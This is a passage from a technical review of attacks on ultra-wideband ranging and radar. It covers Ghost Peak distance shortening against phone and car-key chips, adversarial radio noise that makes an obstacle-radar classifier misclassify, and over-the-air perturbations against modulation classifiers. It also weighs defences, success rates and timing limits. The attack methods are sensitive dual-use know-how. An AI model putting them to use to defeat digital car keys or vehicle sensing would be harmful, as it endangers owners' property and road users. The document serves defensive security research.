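| iPhone | Qorvo DWM3000 | 8.13 m | 3.09% |

All the Apple devices contained the U1 chip, and the NXP and Qorvo chips were on the other end of the link. The last three rows show that one vulnerable chip is enough, because the calculation uses both devices' timestamps. They don't show that the NXP and Qorvo chips accept false peaks themselves.

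Leu and colleagues reduced the measured distance by less than about 10 m when they attacked the second message, and by less than about 5 m when they attacked the third. Both limits correspond to a shift of 67 ns, which is probably how far back the U1 searches. A 12 m reduction therefore required false peaks in both messages of one exchange. The 12.45 m reduction occurred between iPhones 15 m apart, so the reading was still about 2.5 m. The paper's abstract describes a drop from 12 m to 0 m, which is plausible because the possible reduction did not depend on the true distance and some readings at short range were negative.

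The success rates count every measurement shortened by more than twice the largest ordinary error, including many reductions too small to open a door. *UWB Secure Ranging* (2022), from the FiRa Consortium, the industry body that certifies UWB products, proposes counting only false distances that fall in a "critical search window" set for each application. If a car unlocks at 2 m and its owner is 10 m away, only a reduction of at least 8 m can unlock it. Most reductions in the longest published trace were smaller than that.

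Even so, the rates are far above those normally allowed in access systems. Leu and colleagues give typical false acceptance limits of 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million) for gates and 2⁻⁴⁸ for mobile payments. A rate of 4% is about 42,000 times the limit for gates. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of shortening at least one measurement in 17 attempts.

Requiring several short readings in a row would help. At 4% per reading, the probability of five consecutive false readings would be about one in ten million, well within the limit for gates. However, the attack's success rate varied over time and reached 7.7% over one run of 300 measurements, a rate at which five readings would not be enough.

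Yang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *UWBAD*, argue that filtering can easily remove the false distances. Apple's software already did this in one mode, discarding readings more than 1 m from the median of the last 11, but not when an iPhone measured distance to another manufacturer's device. Leu and colleagues are more sceptical because a door has to respond within a second and a moving owner with a key in a pocket also produces outliers.

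### Control over delay, amplitude and phase

A gradient-based attack such as PGD chooses a value for every tap, whereas Ghost Peak produces a random pattern of peaks, and the attacker waits for one that the receiver wrongly detects as the first path. More power makes all the peaks higher, but too much power jams the measurement.

Some receivers clean up the CIR by removing interference between taps. In *Secure Ranging with IEEE 802.15.4z HRP UWB* (2023), Luo, Kalkanli and colleagues at Apple proved that an attacker can exploit this step to create a peak at a chosen tap. The peak's average height is proportional to the gain of the attacker's own path to the receiver. The proof leaves out noise and assumes that the attack drowns out the genuine signal. They confirmed the result numerically, not on a chip.

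| Perturbation | Delay | Amplitude | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM or PGD on the taps | all taps chosen | chosen for each tap, up to ε | chosen if the input includes it |
| Ghost Peak | random | random, with an overall level set by power | not controlled |
| Peak at a chosen tap (theory) | one tap chosen | proportional to the strength of the attacker's path | depends on the attacker's path |
| Early copy of the preamble | chosen, within timing accuracy | set by power | depends on the attacker's path |

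A chip can estimate one CIR from the preamble and another from the STS. The STS protects the timestamp, but it does not protect a neural network that uses the preamble's CIR. The DW1000 predates the STS, so any network trained on its data is unprotected, including the LOS classifier that Ftaimi and Mazri attacked.

### A false first path in front of a classifier

None of the classifier studies described above tested its network against an injected peak, and Leu and colleagues recorded distances, not labels. The eight-tap example suggests what could happen. Its taps are (10, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5), and the classifier subtracts the sum of the later taps from the first, which gives +1, or LOS. Suppose a false peak of height 1 appears three taps before the direct path, and the software starts its window there. The classifier then receives

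(1, 0, 0, 10, 3, 2, 1, 1)

and the score falls from +1 to −16, or NLOS. An FGSM perturbation with the same energy would lower the score by only 2.8. The attacker doesn't need to control the delay precisely either, because the label changes wherever the false peak falls from one to seven taps early. For a classifier that aligns its input to the first path, a crude radio attack can therefore do more damage than an optimised perturbation of the same energy.

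A blocked link produces a weak first peak followed by a much stronger one, so a real classifier might also label the attacked response NLOS. A system that discards NLOS ranges would then reject the falsely short distance, and the attack would only deny service. The same system would also reject the ranges of an owner whose body blocks the key.

With longer inputs, the result depends on the window length. If the false peak is 67 taps early, a 120-tap window still includes the direct path, but a 50-tap window ends before it. A classifier using the 50-tap window would receive mostly noise and the attacker's chance peaks, and its training data probably contains nothing similar.

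### A receiver with a proven limit

Luo and colleagues advise against accepting a first path just because its tap exceeds a threshold. They propose a test that limits how much any single pulse can contribute. The receiver first estimates the channel from the preamble. For each STS pulse, it then subtracts the interference expected from paths later than the candidate tap, and clips the result to between −1 and +1. With x[n] as the clipped value, s[n] as the expected sign and Q as the number of pulses, the score is

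T = (1/√Q) · Σ x[n]·s[n]

The receiver accepts the tap if T is at least γ. For any tap before the true first path, Luo and colleagues prove that

P(accept) ≤ exp(−γ²/2)

In the proof, the attacker's signal for pulse n has to arrive before the attacker knows s[n], so each term is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. Clipping prevents the attacker from compensating with more power. The bound therefore holds for any attack that cannot predict the sequence, including one that also tampers with the preamble.

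For the gate limit of 2⁻²⁰, the bound requires γ ≈ 5.27. A perfect match of 4,096 pulses would score 64, so a genuine path has to reach only about 8% of the maximum. For the payment limit of 2⁻⁴⁸, γ is 8.16, or about 13%. If the genuine path is too weak to reach the threshold, the owner may have to try again, but the attacker's chance of success stays below the limit.

This protects the measured distance but not the rest of the CIR. The bound covers only false paths that arrive before the real one, because later arrivals cannot shorten the measured distance. An attacker who adds a peak after the first path can still change the input of a classifier that uses the whole response. A car could therefore have a guaranteed upper limit on a key's distance and still place the key in the wrong seat.

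### Changes by 2026

Independent tests suggest that a chip's settings strongly affect how often attacks succeed. *FAST* (2024), a working paper from ETH Zurich, describes how to estimate very low success rates from a practical number of trials using importance sampling, which makes rare events more common in the test and then corrects for this. On a Qorvo DWM3000EVB board, success rates ranged from 2⁻¹⁰ to 2⁻¹²⁸ depending on the chip's configuration. The highest rate, about one in a thousand, is far lower than on the U1 but still a thousand times the limit for gates. A well-designed signal also passed the chip's additional consistency checks.

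The next revision of the standard, IEEE 802.15.4ab, is not yet final. Its official scope, in IEEE's *Task Group 4ab (TG4ab)*, includes better accuracy and reliability for "high-integrity ranging" but does not mention a remedy for false first paths. According to IEEE's *P802.15.4ab PAR extension*, the working group planned to start balloting in January 2026 and submit the standard for approval in December. Microwaves & RF's *UWB SoCs Support Latest IEEE Standards in Auto and Smart Device Apps* (2026) reports that STMicroelectronics already has a family of chips for cars and phones that supports both 802.15.4z and the coming revision.

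In *Enhancements to boost UWB range, reliability, and data performance* (2025), the FiRa Consortium announced that it was adding the new features to its specifications while keeping compatibility with 802.15.4z devices. This is convenient for owners of older phones, but a new car that accepts an old phone may also be exposed to the phone's weakness, since one vulnerable chip can shorten the measured distance for both devices.

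The FiRa Consortium's *FiRa Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists expanding certification among the consortium's priorities. For cars, the September 2026 conference talk *UWB Digital Car Key SESIP3 Certification Experience and Security Design Trade-offs* covers the security certification of Samsung's Exynos U100 platform and compares software-only countermeasures with ones that also use hardware. Leu and colleagues had called for independent certification, so this is progress. However, a certificate is weak evidence that a chip rejects false first paths unless the evaluators measured how often it accepts them.

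### Learned detectors

Some researchers have trained neural networks to detect ranging attacks from the CIR. *Channel Reciprocity Based Attack Detection for Securing UWB Ranging by Autoencoder* (Gou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) relies on a radio channel being nearly the same in both directions over a short time, so the two legitimate devices should measure similar responses. An attacker's signal reaches the receiver by a different route and makes the two responses differ.

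Sending a complete CIR with every message would take too long, so each device compresses its own. The compressor is the first half of an autoencoder, a network trained to reduce its input to a few numbers and then reconstruct it. It turns 700 samples into 32 numbers of 4 bits each, or 128 bits in total. The second device includes its 128 bits in its reply, and the first device raises an alarm if too many of them differ from its own.

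Gou and colleagues trained the network only on simulated responses without attacks, then tested it indoors on a Qorvo DW3110 chip, with the devices 10 m apart. They counted an attack as successful if the measured distance fell below 5 m.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Attack success without the detector | 60.067% |
| Attacks missed by the detector | 0.075% |
| Attack success with the detector | 0.045% |
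| False alarms | 2.4% |

The figures are consistent, since 0.075% of 60.067% is 0.045%. The initial rate is much higher than in Ghost Peak because Gou and colleagues switched the chip to a mode that is easier to attack. The remaining 0.045% is still about 470 times the limit for gates. If the detector also missed 0.075% of attacks on a chip with a 4% success rate, the remaining rate would be about 30 times the limit. The detector is therefore a useful addition to a secure receiver but can't replace one.

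The transfer from simulation to a real room is encouraging, but Gou and colleagues don't say how many measurements they made. A rate of 0.045% means one success in about 2,200. Their printed formula sets the alarm threshold at half the usual difference between the two devices' codes without an attack. That would set off the alarm on most legitimate exchanges, so the system they tested must have used a different threshold.

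They also report no adaptive attack. They chose a neural network partly because attackers might imitate simple features such as delay spread, but a neural network's features are also open to attack. With a copy of the network, an attacker could look for a signal that creates an early peak and changes few of the 128 bits. Such a signal would be hard to transmit, since the attacker would have to know the channel and control the peak much better than Ghost Peak allows. Still, the 0.045% was measured against an attacker who ignores the detector, as was the result for the car-key defence of Kolli and colleagues.

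Other detectors need no learning. One, by Joo and colleagues, splits the STS into parts and checks whether they agree on the arrival time. Gou and colleagues cite its detection rate as 96.24%. A real path should appear in every part, while a chance peak usually does not. The results in *FAST* suggest that such checks should be tested against signals designed to pass them.

### Locating a jammer

An attacker can stop a UWB system without creating a false first path. Leu and colleagues found that a strong, well-timed signal prevented the receiver from getting the message, and Yang and colleagues built a jammer from commercial chips that could block every ranging session. The defender then needs to find the transmitter, which Fard and colleagues did in a 2025 study with four receivers at the corners of a 3 × 5 m area.

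Fard and colleagues placed the jammer at 52 positions while a robot carried a legitimate transmitter in a circle. A decision-tree model, XGBoost, located the jammer with a mean error of 20.16 cm, and 80% of its estimates were within 30 cm. They then moved two desks, a chair and some smaller objects in the same room and recorded 16 new positions. The mean error rose to 207.99 cm, and only 3% of estimates were within 30 cm.

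XGBoost used the chip's diagnostic values instead of the CIR taps. The most important values were counts of reception errors, such as failed decoding and rejected preambles, so it located the jammer mainly from how much reception was disrupted at each receiver. The network that reduced the mean error to 34.67 cm used CIR taps, domain-adversarial training (which discourages features that reveal the layout) and labelled samples from the new layout. The 83% improvement therefore reflects a different input, a different training method and new labels.

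A fairer comparison is with the same network without the domain-adversarial part, which had a mean error of 148.02 cm. Fard and colleagues say the two networks differed only in that part. But the plain network did slightly worse than always guessing the average position, which is surprising if it also trained on labelled samples from the new layout. It may not have received the same fine-tuning, so the labels could explain much of the gain.

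The paper also doesn't mention keeping any of the 16 new positions out of the fine-tuning data. The network may have learned to recognise those positions, so its error for a jammer elsewhere in the room could be larger than 34.67 cm. A defender would also have to place a test jammer at known positions to collect new labels every time the furniture changed.

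## Adversarial noise against an ultra-wideband obstacle radar

A car can use a UWB radar to recognise what is in front of it. The radar records the echo of each pulse, and a neural network classifies the obstacle that produced it. In 2022, Guesmi and Alouani designed radio noise that makes such a network misclassify obstacles. Their attacker has only a transmitter, as in the ranging attacks, but the target is a classifier.

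Noise tailored to each echo raised the network's error rate to 87% when it arrived at exactly the right moment, but to only 1% when it arrived at a random moment. Noise designed for random arrival raised the error rate to 84%, but had 25 times the amplitude. These figures appear to come from adding noise to recorded echoes on a computer, so it is still unknown how well the attack works over the air.

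### The radar, the recordings and the network

The radar, an HST-D3 from UMAIN, sends pulses between 3 and 4 GHz and has an effective range of 6 to 10 m. Each recording holds 660 samples taken at 7.69 GHz and covers 86 ns, long enough for echoes from up to 12.9 m away. The high sampling rate suggests that the recordings keep the carrier, the rapid oscillation inside each pulse.

The network has three convolutional layers, two ordinary layers and 89,861 parameters. Guesmi and Alouani trained it on 800 echoes to distinguish cars, pedestrians, cyclists and trams. Its accuracy on 294 test echoes was 99.31%, which means two errors. It has five outputs for the four classes. The fifth may stand for an empty scene, but they don't say.

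The high accuracy is surprising in light of earlier work with the same radar. *OLIMP* (Mimouna, Alouani and colleagues, 2020) describes a data set with the same four classes, recorded over three months on a French university campus. Guesmi and Alouani also collected their echoes on a campus over three months, and they cite this data set but don't name it as their source. Mimouna and colleagues used a simpler classifier and found the radar less useful beyond 6 m. It did poorly on cars and trams, which usually stayed further away for safety.

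Their data set contains only 2 trams and 14 cyclists. If the 1,094 echoes in the attack study come from the same recordings and were split at random, the same tram is in both the training and the test data. The 99.31% would then be weak evidence of accuracy on a different street.

### Perfectly timed noise

Guesmi and Alouani first tested the best case for the attacker, who knew the network's parameters and the exact echo, and whose noise lined up with the echo sample by sample. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent, which they define as one minus accuracy, so the rate before any attack is 0.7%.

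| Budget ε | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 64 | 50 |
| 0.002 | 93 | 87 |
| 0.005 | 98 | 96 |
| 0.007 | 98 | 98 |
| 0.01 | 98 | 98 |

Guesmi and Alouani state the budget ε in the max norm but don't give the scale of the recordings, so readers can't convert ε into a perturbation-to-signal ratio.

At the three smallest budgets, the single-step FGSM matched or beat the iterative PGD. The same happened in the car-key results, and it usually means that the iterative attack has poor settings. This matters less here because both attacks succeed almost every time at the larger budgets, but at ε = 0.002 a better-tuned PGD would probably succeed more than 87% of the time.

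### A delay of one sample

Guesmi and Alouani then shifted the noise by a random number of samples. At ε = 0.002, PGD's success rate fell from 87% to 1%, which is about the network's error rate without an attack. At larger values of ε, the success rate fell by at least 61 percentage points.

Timing matters so much because a delay of one sample shifts the carrier by almost half a cycle. One sample lasts 1/(7.69 GHz) = 0.13 ns. At 3.5 GHz, the middle of the radar's band, a cycle lasts 0.286 ns, so a one-sample delay is 0.455 of a cycle, or 164°. A delay of 180° would turn every peak of the noise into a trough. A one-sample delay therefore nearly inverts the noise, which then pushes the network towards the right class instead of the wrong one.

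A simple model shows what happens at other delays. Suppose the network's score is linear near the echo, and the noise follows its gradient and has equal power at all frequencies from 3 to 4 GHz. After a delay τ, the remaining share of the push is

ρ(τ) = cos(2πf₀τ) · sin(πBτ) / (πBτ)

with f₀ = 3.5 GHz and B = 1 GHz.

| Delay in samples | Delay in ns | Remaining push |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
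| 1 | 0.13 | −0.93 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.39 | −0.51 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

At longer delays, less than a quarter of the push remains, in either direction. Of the 660 possible shifts, early or late, only 5 leave more than a quarter of the push in the direction the attacker wants. The real noise also contained frequencies outside the radar's band, which lose their alignment even faster. The effect should therefore fall to almost nothing.

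A radio signal travels 3.9 cm in 0.13 ns. Even an attacker who knew when the radar would transmit would need to know the distance to its antenna to within about a centimetre, and a car moving at 10 m/s covers 3.9 cm in 4 milliseconds.

### Classifiers that tolerate a delay

Timing is also a problem for other radio attacks. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (Xing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) lists clock drift among the distortions that can stop a perturbation designed on a computer from working. But the effect varies greatly in size between systems.

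Much of the evidence concerns modulation classifiers, which are networks that identify how a radio signal encodes data. In a simulation, *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (2019) found that moving the input window by four samples restored 20% of accuracy under an FGSM attack with noise 12 dB weaker than the signal. Shifts of more than eight samples weakened the attack little further. The test used signals with the carrier removed, and each symbol, the unit that carries the data, lasted eight samples. The attack therefore weakened over half a symbol, whereas the radar attack reverses within half a carrier cycle.

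Sadeghi and Larsson found that a universal perturbation, a single noise pattern used for all inputs, was almost as effective against a modulation classifier after a random shift. *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports a similar result with real transmissions. Noise sent with random delays from a separate radio was only moderately less effective than noise sent from the same device as the signal.

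The likely reason is that the tasks differ. A modulation classifier has to give the same answer whenever its window starts, so it learns during training to ignore position. In an obstacle radar, position in the recording corresponds to distance, which is useful information for the network.

LoRa, a type of low-power, long-range radio, begins each packet with eight copies of a known signal, which gives an attacker some help with timing. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* assumes that the attacker listens to the first two copies and then transmits. The noise misses the start of the packet, but it still worked better than unsynchronised noise, and more power made up most of the loss. This test, too, added the noise to recorded packets. The study allowed a further delay of up to 1 millisecond, which is as long as 11,000 of the radar's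 recordings, so an attacker who waits to hear a radar pulse has almost no time to respond.

### One noise for every echo and every arrival time

Guesmi and Alouani added four constraints in turn to make the attack practical, and called the final version the adversarial radio noise attack (a-RNA). The first removes the need to know the echo in advance. A single noise v must satisfy

C(x + v) ≠ C(x) for most x, with |vⱼ| ≤ ε for every sample j

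where C(x) is the label that the network gives to echo x. They built this universal noise in two ways, with PGD and with FGSM as the inner step. The table gives success in per cent with perfect timing.

| Inner step | ε = 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 57 | 60 | 70 | 82 | 92 |
| FGSM | 69 | 89 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The constraint means the noise must be much stronger. The FGSM version needs ε = 0.02 to reach 89%, while noise tailored to each echo reached 93% at ε = 0.002, with a tenth of the amplitude and a hundredth of the power.

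The attack's success rate may level off at 90% because the noise makes every echo look like the same class. This happened in the LoRa study, where success also levelled off at 90%. Strong noise made every packet look as if it came from one device, so packets that really came from that device still counted as correct. Similarly, if the radar noise makes every echo look like a tram, success cannot exceed the share of echoes that are not trams. Guesmi and Alouani don't report which wrong labels the network gave, or how many echoes each class had.

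The danger of a misclassification depends on which wrong label the classifier gives. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a tram should still brake, but if the fifth output does mean an empty scene, a pedestrian given that label would be in much greater danger.

With random timing, the universal noise lost 36 percentage points at ε = 0.05. The second constraint therefore requires the noise to work at any delay k:

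C(x + shift(v, k)) ≠ C(x) for most x and any k from 0 to 660

The attacker transmits the noise in a continuous loop, so any part delayed past the end of the recording reappears at the beginning. Each update during the design uses a random delay, so the final noise averages over many delays. At ε = 0.05, this noise had a success rate 30 points higher than ordinary universal noise with random timing. Based on the figures above, its success rate was about 85%.

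### Staying within the radar's band

The first defence is to filter the input. A radar knows which frequencies it sends, so it can remove everything else before classification. Guesmi and Alouani found the range that contains 95% of the power of ordinary echoes and discarded the rest, with no noticeable loss of accuracy on clean echoes. (As printed, their procedure swaps the two cut-off frequencies and would delete the whole signal, which is presumably a slip.)

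The filter reduced the attack's success at ε = 0.05 by 34% for ordinary universal noise and by 20% for noise designed to work at any delay. Both kinds of noise contained many frequencies that no echo would have.

The third constraint restricts the noise to the filter's band:

V(f) = 0 unless f_min ≤ |f| ≤ f_max

where V(f) is the spectrum of v. The design now applies the filter to the noise after every update. With the filter switched on and random timing, success at ε = 0.05 was 84%. The defender cannot remove this noise by filtering without also removing part of the echo.

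Filtering still leaves the attacker fewer values to choose. A signal that is 1 GHz wide and 86 ns long has about 2 × 1 × 86 = 172 independent values, compared with 660 in an unfiltered recording, so the attack worked with roughly a quarter as many.

It is odd that noise in this band can work at most delays at all. Suppose again that the network's score is linear, with weights w over d samples. Averaged over all delays, the noise changes the score by

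(1/d) · (Σ wⱼ) · (Σ vⱼ)

Noise between 3 and 4 GHz swings equally above and below zero, so Σ vⱼ is zero and the changes at different delays average to zero. The successful noise must therefore exploit the network's non-linear parts, or push echoes towards different wrong classes at different delays. The pooling layers are a plausible weak point because they keep the larger of each pair of neighbouring values, which makes the network respond to a pattern in much the same way wherever it occurs. Guesmi and Alouani did not investigate why the noise worked.

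### Shorter noise and spectrum sensing

Concentrating the noise in the radar's band makes it easier to detect. A radar can listen while it is not transmitting and check whether anyone else is using its frequencies, which is called spectrum sensing. To make the noise less conspicuous, the fourth constraint limits its duration to σ samples:

length(v) ≤ σ

Guesmi and Alouani tried lengths from 30 to 600 samples. The table gives the strength of the noise spectrum at ε = 0.03, in their units.

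| Length in samples | Duration in ns | Average magnitude | Largest magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.5 | 0.067 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 13 | 0.119 | 0.80 |
| 200 | 26 | 0.137 | 1.14 |
| 400 | 52 | 0.209 | 2.32 |
| 600 | 78 | 0.262 | 3.68 |

Shorter noise has a weaker spectrum mainly because it contains less energy. A common detector adds up the power in a frequency band over some period and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. If that period is 78 ns, a 6.5 ns burst contributes about a twelfth as much energy as noise that lasts the whole time. A detector with a 6.5 ns period would detect the short burst as easily as the longer noise. Guesmi and Alouani did not run a detector, so their claim that the noise can escape detection rests on the magnitudes alone.

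They also point out that an attacker could avoid this kind of sensing by transmitting only while the radar is active, although they did not test this. A radar that listens between its own pulses would not detect such an attacker.

Shorter noise was also less effective. The best-known comparison, 54% success for a-RNA and 17% for white noise at ε = 0.02, used noise 600 samples long, which Guesmi and Alouani treat as full size, so it doesn't show how well a short burst works. But in this test they added only one burst per echo, starting at a random time. If every starting time was equally likely, on average only 327 of the 600 samples fell within the recording.

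The white noise was a weak baseline. Its energy is spread over all frequencies, so only about a quarter of it lies between 3 and 4 GHz. If "the same magnitude" means the same largest value, Gaussian noise of this length can also have as little as a tenth of the energy of noise that stays near the limit throughout. A comparison with random noise of the same energy and frequency band as the attack would have shown how much of the gap comes from the attack's design.

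### Subtracting a known noise

If an attacker always sends the same universal noise, the defender may be able to learn it and subtract it from the signal, as Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems*. Guesmi and Alouani did not test this weakness. A radar could learn looped noise by recording between its own pulses.

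But the defender then has the same timing problem as the attacker. If the subtraction is off by a phase angle θ, the remaining noise has 2 · sin(θ/2) times its original amplitude. For a delay of one sample, θ is 164° and the factor is 1.98, which almost doubles the noise. A radar would have to estimate the noise's arrival time to a small fraction of a sample, separately for each recording. That may be possible with strong noise, which is easy to measure. Weak noise would be harder to subtract, but it also does less harm.

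### Adversarial training

Guesmi and Alouani also trained the network on echoes attacked with PGD at ε = 0.002. Each attack took 20 steps of 0.0005, more than enough to reach the ε limit. After 500 passes through the data, accuracy on clean echoes was 99%.

Adversarial training made weak noise less effective, but stronger noise largely overcame this defence, as did noise that repeated throughout the recording instead of arriving as a single burst. This was predictable because the a-RNA budgets of 0.02 and 0.05 are 10 and 25 times the training budget, and the training noise was perfectly timed and tailored to each echo.

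A better defence would train on looped, band-limited noise with random delays and budgets of up to 0.05. Guesmi and Alouani warn that training at larger budgets could reduce accuracy on clean echoes, but they did not measure this. They also don't say whether they designed new noise against the adversarially trained network. If they reused the noise designed for the original network, an attacker who knew about the adversarial training could probably design more effective noise.

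### Time shifts without an attacker

Radar classifiers can also be sensitive to the timing of the echo. *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification* (Czerkawski, Clemente and colleagues, 2022) tested two networks that recognise human activities such as walking, falling or picking up an object. The data came from a radar that sweeps its frequency instead of sending short pulses. The networks' input was a map of speed over time, in which moving arms and legs leave a characteristic pattern called the micro-Doppler signature.

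Czerkawski and colleagues used 1,752 recordings of six activities. They shifted each test recording by up to 20 time steps (about 4 milliseconds each for most recordings) and kept the shift that was worst for the network. They also attacked the networks with PGD. The table gives the accuracy of the two networks, A and B, in per cent.

| Input and training | Unchanged (A / B) | Worst time shift (A / B) | PGD (A / B) |
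|---|---|---|---|
| Speed over time, ordinary | 86 / 89 | 76 / 77 | 0 / 0 |
| Speed over time, with shifted samples | 91 / 78 | 84 / 70 | 4 / 0 |
| Speed over time, with PGD samples | 79 / 84 | 58 / 78 | 20 / 40 |
| Speed over time, with both | 90 / 84 | 81 / 74 | 32 / 35 |
| Without phase, ordinary | 88 / 85 | 85 / 86 | 58 / 27 |
| Without phase, with PGD samples | 87 / 87 | 83 / 86 | 81 / 80 |

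Shifts alone lowered the accuracy of the ordinary networks by 10 and 12 percentage points. Network A classified one recording of a person picking up an object as "sitting down" at shifts of 5, 9, 13 and 17 steps. Czerkawski and colleagues suggest that the network had learned features tied to particular positions.

Part of the loss of 10 to 12 points may come from stretching and cutting the recordings rather than from shifting them. To make room for the shifts, they stretched each recording from 128 to 148 steps and cut out a window of 128. Even an unshifted test sample was therefore about 16% slower than the original and missed the end of the movement.

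Training on shifted samples helped network A but made the smaller network B worse in every respect except its accuracy under PGD, which stayed at zero. Changing the input worked better. For each speed, Czerkawski and colleagues took the Fourier transform over time and kept only its magnitude. If the samples wrap round, a shift changes only the phase of the transform:

|FFT(shift(x, k))| = |FFT(x)|

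The network then has no information about when a movement began, so time shifts reduce its accuracy little or not at all. Accuracy under PGD also rose, to between 27% and 81%, depending on the network and its training. Czerkawski and colleagues don't state the PGD budget or whether the attack perturbed the original map or the transformed one. The same numerical budget could allow a stronger attack on one input than on the other, so the gain under PGD is less certain than the gain under time shifts.

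An obstacle radar could use the same transform, but it is unlikely to stop a-RNA. The noise and the echo add up before the transform, and the network receives

|X(f) + V(f) · e^(−j2πfτ)|

where X(f) is the spectrum of the echo and τ is the delay of the noise. This still depends on τ, so timing would continue to matter at frequencies where the noise and the echo have similar strength. Where the noise is much stronger, its timing would hardly matter at all, which would help the attacker. Discarding the phase also removes most of the information about distance.

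### Added to recordings or sent through the air

The attack paper's tabulated results are almost certainly simulations, although its wording suggests a physical experiment. Guesmi and Alouani write of injecting noise into the wireless channel and equip their attacker with a directional antenna and a USRP, a common type of software-controlled radio. But their formulas add the noise to recorded echoes, and the success rates are shares of the test samples. Their description of the experiment covers the radar and the data collection in detail and gives no transmitter model, power or position.

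Guesmi and Alouani make their only statements about real conditions near the end of the paper. They say they tested different distances with a clear line of sight between attacker and radar, and that the attack kept working as long as the noise was strong enough to make up for the distance. They also say the attack fails without a line of sight. They give no data for either statement, and it isn't clear whether these tests used a transmitter.

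The survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) found that most earlier attacks on radio-based activity recognition added the perturbation directly to the input data.

Transmitting the noise over the air would raise problems that the simulation leaves out. The transmitter would have to produce an arbitrary waveform about 1 GHz wide, but many software-defined radios can handle only a few hundred megahertz at a time. Many short-range radars also build each recording from the echoes of many pulses. If the HST-D3 does this, noise that is not synchronised with the pulses would partly average out. Looped noise could avoid this only if its period matched the interval between pulses.

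The attacker has an advantage because the noise travels only one way. The radar's signal has to reach the obstacle and return, so the echo's power falls with roughly the fourth power of distance, while the noise's power falls with the square. If the attacker and the obstacle are equally far from the radar, doubling that distance makes the noise about four times stronger relative to the echo.

A recent experiment with two real radars shows how hard the timing is. *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks* (2026) describes a 76 to 81 GHz radar that forms images of nearby objects, and a second radar near the target that transmits a time-aligned attack signal. The attack produced a convincing false target, but the need for synchronisation made usable attack signals much harder to collect than clean data, and getting one often took many trials.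 The researchers controlled both radars, which a roadside attacker would not.

The failure without a line of sight is consistent with the calculation for a one-sample delay. Reflections bring several copies of the noise to the radar, and a copy whose path is 3.9 cm longer arrives almost reversed. Guesmi and Alouani designed their noise for a single copy at an unknown delay and left channels with reflections to future work.

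## How the radio channel changes a perturbation sent to a signal classifier

Researchers have modelled the attacker's channel more fully for modulation classifiers, which identify how a signal encodes its bits, and for device classifiers, which recognise a transmitter by small imperfections in its hardware.

In simulations, perturbations that ignore the channel have little effect at low power, while perturbations designed for it can work well. Measurements with real radios are scarce. In one test, an attacker's replayed recordings of a device passed for that device only 30% of the time, compared with up to 97% for signals the attacker shaped using the classifier's output.

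### A perturbation that arrives intact

Sadeghi and Larsson made the first attack of this kind on a modulation classifier in 2018. They used a public set of 220,000 software-generated signals with 11 modulation types, at signal-to-noise ratios from −20 to 18 dB. Each signal has 128 complex samples, or 256 real numbers. They used half of the signals for training and half for testing.

The white-box attack looks for the weakest perturbation that changes the classifier's output. For each wrong label, it computes the direction that moves the signal towards that label fastest, then uses repeated halving to search for the shortest step in that direction that changes the output. It keeps the shortest step found across all the wrong labels. FGSM, by contrast, always takes a step of the full size ε.

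When the perturbation was about as strong as the receiver's noise, the network misclassified every signal at all three signal-to-noise ratios plotted. Perturbations ten or more times weaker than the noise still cut accuracy considerably.

Sadeghi and Larsson also built a universal perturbation. They computed the loss gradient for a sample of inputs, scaled each gradient to unit length, and took the first principal component, which is the direction along which the gradients vary most. This took 0.3 seconds, compared with 20 to 30 seconds for the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. At a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) of −10 dB, the perturbation halved accuracy, while Gaussian noise of the same power reduced it far less. The printed algorithm does not specify which sign to give the principal component v. Both v and −v are valid, but one may push most signals towards an error and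 the other away from it, so an attacker would have to test both.

In all these experiments, the receiver gets x + r, so the perturbation arrives exactly as designed. Sadeghi and Larsson relaxed several other assumptions, including that the attacker knows the input, the network and the timing, but they did not model how the channel between the attacker and the receiver changes r.

### The attacker's channel

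Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels*, added that path. They write the received signal as

r = h_t x + h_a δ + n

where x is the legitimate signal, δ is the perturbation as sent, and n is noise. The channels h_t, from the legitimate transmitter, and h_a, from the attacker, are lists of complex gains, one per sample. A gain can scale and rotate a sample but cannot smear it over its neighbours. The energy limit applies to what the attacker sends, so ‖δ‖² ≤ P_max.

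The experiment used the same data and network as Sadeghi and Larsson, but added simulated fading, the random variation in signal strength and phase that occurs when reflections combine. A low-power perturbation designed without accounting for the channel h_a left accuracy close to its level without an attack, because the channel weakened the perturbation and changed its direction to one that had little effect on the network's output.

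A first-order calculation shows how the attacker can correct for this. If g_j is the gradient of the loss at sample j and * marks a complex conjugate, the perturbation changes the loss by about

Re( Σ g_j* · h_j · δ_j )

Kim and colleagues tried three corrections:

- channel inversion, with δ_j proportional to g_j / h_j, which makes the intended pattern arrive undistorted;
- a least-squares compromise, with δ_j proportional to h_j* g_j / (|h_j|² + λ);
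- maximum received power, with δ_j proportional to h_j* g_j, which undoes each rotation and puts more energy where the channel is strong.

The last design gives the largest first-order change for a given transmitted energy, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Inversion does badly because it wastes energy on samples with weak gains. Suppose two samples both have a gradient of 1, their gains have strengths 1 and 0.1, and the transmitted energy is 1.

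| Design | Push if both samples arrive in phase | Push if the strong sample arrives 90° out |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the channel | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Invert the channel | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Maximise received power | 1.00 | 1.00 |

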